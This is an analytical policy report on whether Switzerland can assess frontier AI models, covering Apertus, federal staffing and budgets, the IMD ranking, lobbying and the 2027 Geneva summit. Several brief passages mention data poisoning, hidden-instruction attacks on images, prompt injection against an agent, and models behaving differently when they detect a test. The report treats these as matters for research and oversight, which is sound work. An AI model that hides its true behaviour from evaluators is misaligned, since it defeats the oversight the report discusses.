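Researchers can study Apertus in ways that would require permission from OpenAI or Anthropic for those companies' models. They can search its training data to check whether a private address in an answer came from there, without collecting nine terabytes of internet text as a substitute. They can add harmful documents to the data, retrain a small version and measure the difference. They can also hide instructions in a picture and trace their effect inside the model. Nobody can withdraw a copy once a researcher has downloaded it.

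Apertus is much less useful for finding out what the most capable systems can do. Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* describes it as competitive with open models of the same size, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says its purpose is to be transparent and trustworthy, and that it isn't meant to compete with frontier models. It passed four million downloads in its first year, but weaknesses on important tasks still limited its use, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

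If Apertus fails to break into a computer network, a stronger model may still succeed. A defence that works on Apertus may also fail against a model that is better at detecting tests. Swiss researchers still need access to the companies' models to study such questions, and they need a company's permission to test a model before its release.

The initiative's budget for people is also small. In 2025 it had about CHF 2 million for project staff, equal to about 27 first-year doctoral salaries, plus four engineers shared by all projects. AI safety was one of nine named subjects, and the call reserved no money for it. Applicants also had to add matching funds of 50% and include a professor or other senior researcher from the federal institutes. These conditions are hardest on a small safety group with no reserves, which could win plenty of computing time on Alps and still be unable to hire the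 two or three researchers it needs to use that time.

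## Government and lobbying records: whether Switzerland can assess AI systems and make policy on them

Switzerland does not appear to have an AI safety or security institute, and no federal office lists testing frontier models among its duties. Swiss officials can write AI rules and negotiate treaties, but there is little sign that they could check a company's claim that its new model is safe. Officials blame the gaps in federal AI expertise on scarce resources. The public record supports this explanation better than the theory that the companies' Zurich offices hired away the people the government needed.

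### Lawyers and data scientists, but no model testers

Several federal offices share responsibility for AI. The table combines the overview in the Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence* with the cybersecurity office's role in the Bundeskanzlei's *Umsetzungsplan KI-Teilstrategie*, a plan for AI in the federal administration. (Bundeskanzlei is the Chancellery's German name.)

| Federal body | Main work on AI |
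|---|---|
| Federal Office of Justice | drafting the AI bill |
| Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) | voluntary codes and other non-binding measures |
| Directorate of International Law | international AI rules |
| Federal Chancellery | strategy and rules for the administration's own use of AI |
| Data Science Competence Center, part of the Federal Statistical Office | data science services for other offices |
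| Federal Office for Cybersecurity | helping to write requirements for federal AI systems |

The Chancellery gives no staff numbers for this work. The Data Science Competence Center probably has the most hands-on technical experience, since it builds simple prototypes to test whether other offices' AI projects are feasible. Someone who can build a tool for sorting tax returns has some of the skills needed to test a frontier model, but would still have to learn how to attack one.

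The defence department's Cyber-Defence Campus supports research on AI security, including Edoardo Debenedetti's doctorate at ETH. The canton of Zurich has extended its AI Innovation Sandbox through 2029, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The sandbox helps organisations try out AI applications and settle legal questions, but it does not test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

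The federal government is much stronger on law and diplomacy than on testing AI systems. Thomas Schneider, an official at the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), chaired the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention, which Switzerland signed in March 2025. A month earlier, OFCOM had given the government a 37-page report on its options, *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025). The planned law will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision, and lawyers can draft most of it without testing a model. Supervision is harder because someone will eventually have to test whether a system does what its supplier promises.

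The government set up a network called CNAI to share AI knowledge between offices, and reviewed it after about two years. The Federal Chancellery concluded in *Weiterentwicklung der Koordination für den Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025) that CNAI had too few resources. Demand for advice had risen sharply with the spread of generative AI. Neither CNAI's central office nor its two expert hubs could respond adequately, and some important subjects had no coverage.

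These findings concern the administration's own use of AI, such as whether an office may buy a chatbot and what the contract should contain. But a government that struggles with these questions is unlikely to have specialists to spare for testing frontier models, which is harder.

In September 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, announced that it would examine expanding a federal AI coordination office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Council announced priorities for 2026*. Three months later the Chancellery ruled out a separate AI office in the short term and proposed strengthening the federal Competence Network for Artificial Intelligence (CNAI) instead. Since February 2026 the Chancellery has run the network's contact point itself.

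### What the United Kingdom did differently

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute tests frontier models, some of them before release, and does research, including a study of poisoned training data with Anthropic and Javier Rando. It had dozens of technical staff within about a year. Its early recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

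London has a much larger concentration of AI companies than Zurich, and the British government still built a team to test AI systems. Some of the team's senior members came from those companies. Nobody is publicly known to have made a comparable move from a Zurich office to the Swiss federal administration, but the administration has had no similar institute they could have joined.

The UK is an imperfect comparison because it has about eight times Switzerland's population, a larger pool of specialists, and a government that made the institute a political priority. A Swiss team of the same relative size might have only a handful of people. Ten specialists at the top of federal pay class 23 would cost about CHF 1.5 million a year in salaries. At Anthropic's lowest advertised Zurich salary, which federal pay rules would make very hard to match, they would cost CHF 2.8 million a year, a little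 over half of what the ETH Board gives the Swiss AI Initiative in an average year.

Switzerland already has the computers for such a team, but as a small country it may find it harder than the UK did to get access to unreleased models.

### The IMD ranking: strong on talent, weak on AI governance

In November 2026 IMD, a business school in Lausanne, ranked Switzerland ninth of 70 economies in its World Digital and AI Ranking. Netzwoche's *Schweiz verliert im KI-Ranking an Boden* (2026) reports that it was third a year earlier. In the 2026 ranking, Switzerland came third for talent and first for its general regulatory framework, but 31st for digital and AI governance. On narrower measures, it was 37th for AI laws passed, 41st for its AI regulatory framework and 45th for carrying out its national AI strategy.

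IMD did not design the ranking to test the case against the offices, though critics might cite these numbers because Switzerland has the talent and the government seems not to benefit from it. According to IMD's *The detailed methodology behind the ranking* (2026), the index has five factors: governance, technology and infrastructure, efficiency, workforce development, and values. Each factor has three sub-factors, which draw on 88 criteria in all, and each sub-factor counts for about 6.7% of the total. Statistics make up two thirds of the final score, and a survey of executives makes up the rest.

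An index like this compares whole economies and doesn't track people moving between employers. A country that chooses to have few AI laws will also score low on a count of them, however many experts its government employs. Switzerland made roughly that choice in February 2025, when the Federal Council decided to limit general AI rules to a few areas affecting fundamental rights.

Company hiring could widen the gap between the two results without weakening the state. If Google brings a researcher from Paris to Zurich, Switzerland's talent score may rise while the number of AI experts in Bern stays the same. This is a realistic possibility, since Switzerland ranked first for highly skilled foreign workers. IMD also found that many European countries are slow to put strong governance into practice, and most of them have no cluster of frontier AI offices like Zurich's.

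The fall is hard to interpret. IMD's *Switzerland leads 69 nations in digital competitiveness* (2025) ranked the country first, not third, so the third-place figure may be a recalculation under the new method. Netzwoche advises caution in comparing the two years. On digital and AI governance, Switzerland dropped from 3rd to 31st in a single year. Federal offices can't have lost that much expertise in that time, but new criteria or new laws in other countries could easily cause such a drop.

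### Too few funded posts, or nobody to fill them?

The Swiss government could be short of AI experts because AI companies hire the people it needs or because it funds too few posts. In the first case, posts would stay vacant for a long time, candidates would refuse offers, and officials would leave for Google or Anthropic. In the second, budgets would be small, projects would stop for lack of money, and staff would have more requests than they could handle.

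The published evidence fits the second description much better. In September 2026 the government had CHF 2 million for measures to help federal offices use AI, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bundesverwaltung streicht wegen knapper Mittel zwei von sechs KI-Massnahmen* (2026). It cut the measures from eight to six (the headline's "two of six" is a mistake) and postponed a shared catalogue of AI tools and a staff handbook. Netzwoche's *Bundesverwaltung kündigt neue Priorisierung ihrer KI-Projekte an* (2026) also attributes the cut to a reduced budget, and reports that the remaining measures are to run from 2026 to 2028.

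The whole CHF 2 million would pay about 13 specialists at the top of class 23 for one year, or four for three years. Federal offices had 116 AI projects under way at the time. Most offices presumably pay for their own projects, so the CHF 2 million is not the whole federal AI budget, but it is very little for expertise shared by all of them.

Staff figures support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The Chancellery grew from 216 to 317 full-time posts between 2020 and 2025, according to Tages-Anzeiger figures reported in *So stockt der Bund sein Informatikpersonal auf* (Muanza, 2026). But 80% of the increase came from transferring existing teams from other offices. Only eleven of the new posts were for strengthening digital transformation across the departments, and AI is just one part of that work.

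The federal IT office gained 487 posts in the same period. About two thirds came from the defence department, which leaves roughly 160 from other sources. So the government probably managed to recruit a fair number of IT staff while Google was a large employer in Zurich. This doesn't show that it could recruit someone to test frontier models, who would be much rarer and more expensive than a systems administrator.

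Part of the problem may be that the government prefers buying services to creating posts. In March 2026 it was looking for suppliers of data and AI services worth CHF 57 million, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026). The sum includes data work, so it isn't directly comparable with the CHF 2 million, but it suggests that money is easier to find for outside help than for permanent staff. The Bundeskanzlei acknowledges that without in-house skills, the administration will depend more on external consultants.

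Critics of the companies' offices could reasonably reply that crowding out may be one reason so few posts exist, because a government office head who expects every good candidate to choose Google may never ask for a post. The pay gap makes this plausible. But CNAI's unanswered requests were mostly about ordinary uses of AI, and an adviser on chatbot contracts does not need the skills that Anthropic pays for.

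Funding is therefore the first obstacle, and company hiring might be the second. The government could test this fairly cheaply by advertising five permanent posts for model testers and publishing how many qualified people applied, how many refused an offer and where those who refused went instead.

### How companies take part in Swiss AI policy

The public consultation on Switzerland's AI bill should produce the best written evidence of what the frontier companies want from Swiss AI law, but it has not started. The government holds a consultation before it sends a major bill to parliament. Anyone can comment, and the government later publishes the replies. The Federal Office of Justice was supposed to have the AI bill ready for consultation by the end of 2026, but Swiss IT Magazine reports that the consultation will begin in spring 2027. Until then, most of the companies' visible influence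 is through associations, advisory meetings and events.

The clearest match between a business request and a government decision involves economiesuisse, the business federation. In February 2025 economiesuisse opposed general restrictions on AI technology, asked for targeted rules in sectors where the law had gaps, and welcomed voluntary industry agreements. By October 2026 the government's plan was very similar. General rules would cover only fundamental rights issues, such as data protection and non-discrimination, and other legal changes would be made sector by sector where possible. OFCOM had also published a toolkit for companies and associations that want to write voluntary codes.

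The close match between the federation's position and the Federal Council's decision is weak evidence of influence, because the federation published its statement on the day the decision was announced and described the decision as a continuation of existing policy. The federation may have lobbied for the same approach earlier, but the government could also have reached it alone. The federation's position isn't good evidence of what Google or Microsoft wanted either, because it represents many industries.

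The plan also had support outside business. In February 2026 ministers discussed voluntary AI measures with people from politics, business, universities and civil society, and the participants broadly welcomed the approach, according to the Federal Council's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026). The government did not name the companies that attended. Publishing the list would make such meetings easier to judge.

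Parliament is a more direct example of company access. Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) reports that about 30 of parliament's 246 members founded a group on AI in autumn 2026, with support from Salesforce, a software company, and SwissAI, an association of AI users. The group plans two events a year during parliamentary sessions, as well as visits to companies and institutions. Its president, Dominik Blunschy, said that parliament must understand how the technology works before deciding on rules for it.

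Blunschy is right about that, and members of a part-time parliament have few experts of their own to ask. But Salesforce sells AI products and will have an interest in the law that these members vote on. It is not one of the four frontier companies in this dispute, so companies evidently don't need to train frontier models to gain this kind of access, and closing the frontier companies' Zurich offices would not end lobbying in Bern.

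Company staff may also influence opinion through public statements. Urs Hölzle, a senior Google engineer, said on an EPFL podcast that the European Union was "stuck in a defensive mindset" about AI, Swissinfo reported. His remark does not show that Google asked the government for anything.

Business groups sometimes ask for measures that would also help independent researchers. The *AI Action Plan for Switzerland* (2025) from digitalswitzerland proposed spending more on research, including at ETH, and opening supercomputers to researchers and industry. A safety group at ETH would have good reason to support both proposals.

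### Expert contacts and dependence

Defenders of the offices can argue that having experts nearby improves policy. Suppose an OFCOM official needs to know whether a hospital can protect an AI agent against prompt injection. An engineer at Google in Zurich might explain in an hour what would take the official weeks to work out from published papers. Google also employs people in Switzerland and has a reputation to protect there, which gives it some reason to answer the official's questions.

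However, the engineer's employer also sells AI agents and decides what he may tell her. She can compare his answers with a colleague's tests of the product or with what Florian Tramèr's group at ETH tells her. Without either, she has to trust the company. Contacts like this are therefore more useful and less risky for a government that already has some experts.

The research offices may also be less useful contacts than they appear. Someone who designs model architectures at Anthropic in Zurich probably has no say over whether a foreign government can test the next model. People in San Francisco are more likely to decide that, and a Swiss official might have more success working with the UK institute, which already deals with them.

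### The Geneva summit in June 2027

Switzerland will host the next international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The department responsible for communications is organising it with help from the foreign ministry. The existing budget and contributions from unnamed third parties will pay for it, according to the Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). If the third parties include frontier companies, the government should publish how much they contribute and any conditions.

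The summit has already exposed a disagreement about how much Switzerland should ask of the companies. In July 2026, Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, called for international AI regulation to be as lean as possible, according to *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026). By October, members of every parliamentary group in the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, wanted global AI risks at the centre of the summit, according to Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026).

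Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, filed a motion with 14 other members of parliament asking the government to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty on severe risks from especially powerful AI. The Federal Council opposed the motion in November, although it shared some of her concerns, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). The government may have opposed it for diplomatic reasons, since a treaty without the United States or China would achieve little. Company pressure is another possible explanation, but there is no public evidence of it.

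Even a modest agreement, such as minimum standards for the most capable models, would raise technical questions. Someone would have to propose which dangerous abilities to test for, what result counts as a failure, and how to tell whether a model was behaving differently because it had detected the test. Swiss diplomats can lead the negotiations, but they would need specialists to answer these questions.

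Switzerland could consult, for example, Tramèr's group, the developers of Apertus and EPFL graduates abroad such as Maksym Andriushchenko. The frontier companies could also supply experts, who would know more than anyone else about unreleased models.

The names and employers of the summit's technical advisers will therefore be better evidence of Swiss policy capacity than any ranking. Officials will benefit from the Zurich offices without depending on them if ETH and EPFL researchers draft the proposals and company staff comment, but the critics' warning about dependence will look well founded if company staff write the first drafts because nobody in the federal government can. About six months remain, which is hardly enough time to recruit a federal testing team, so the government will have to rely on universities, other countries or the companies for most of its technical expertise.
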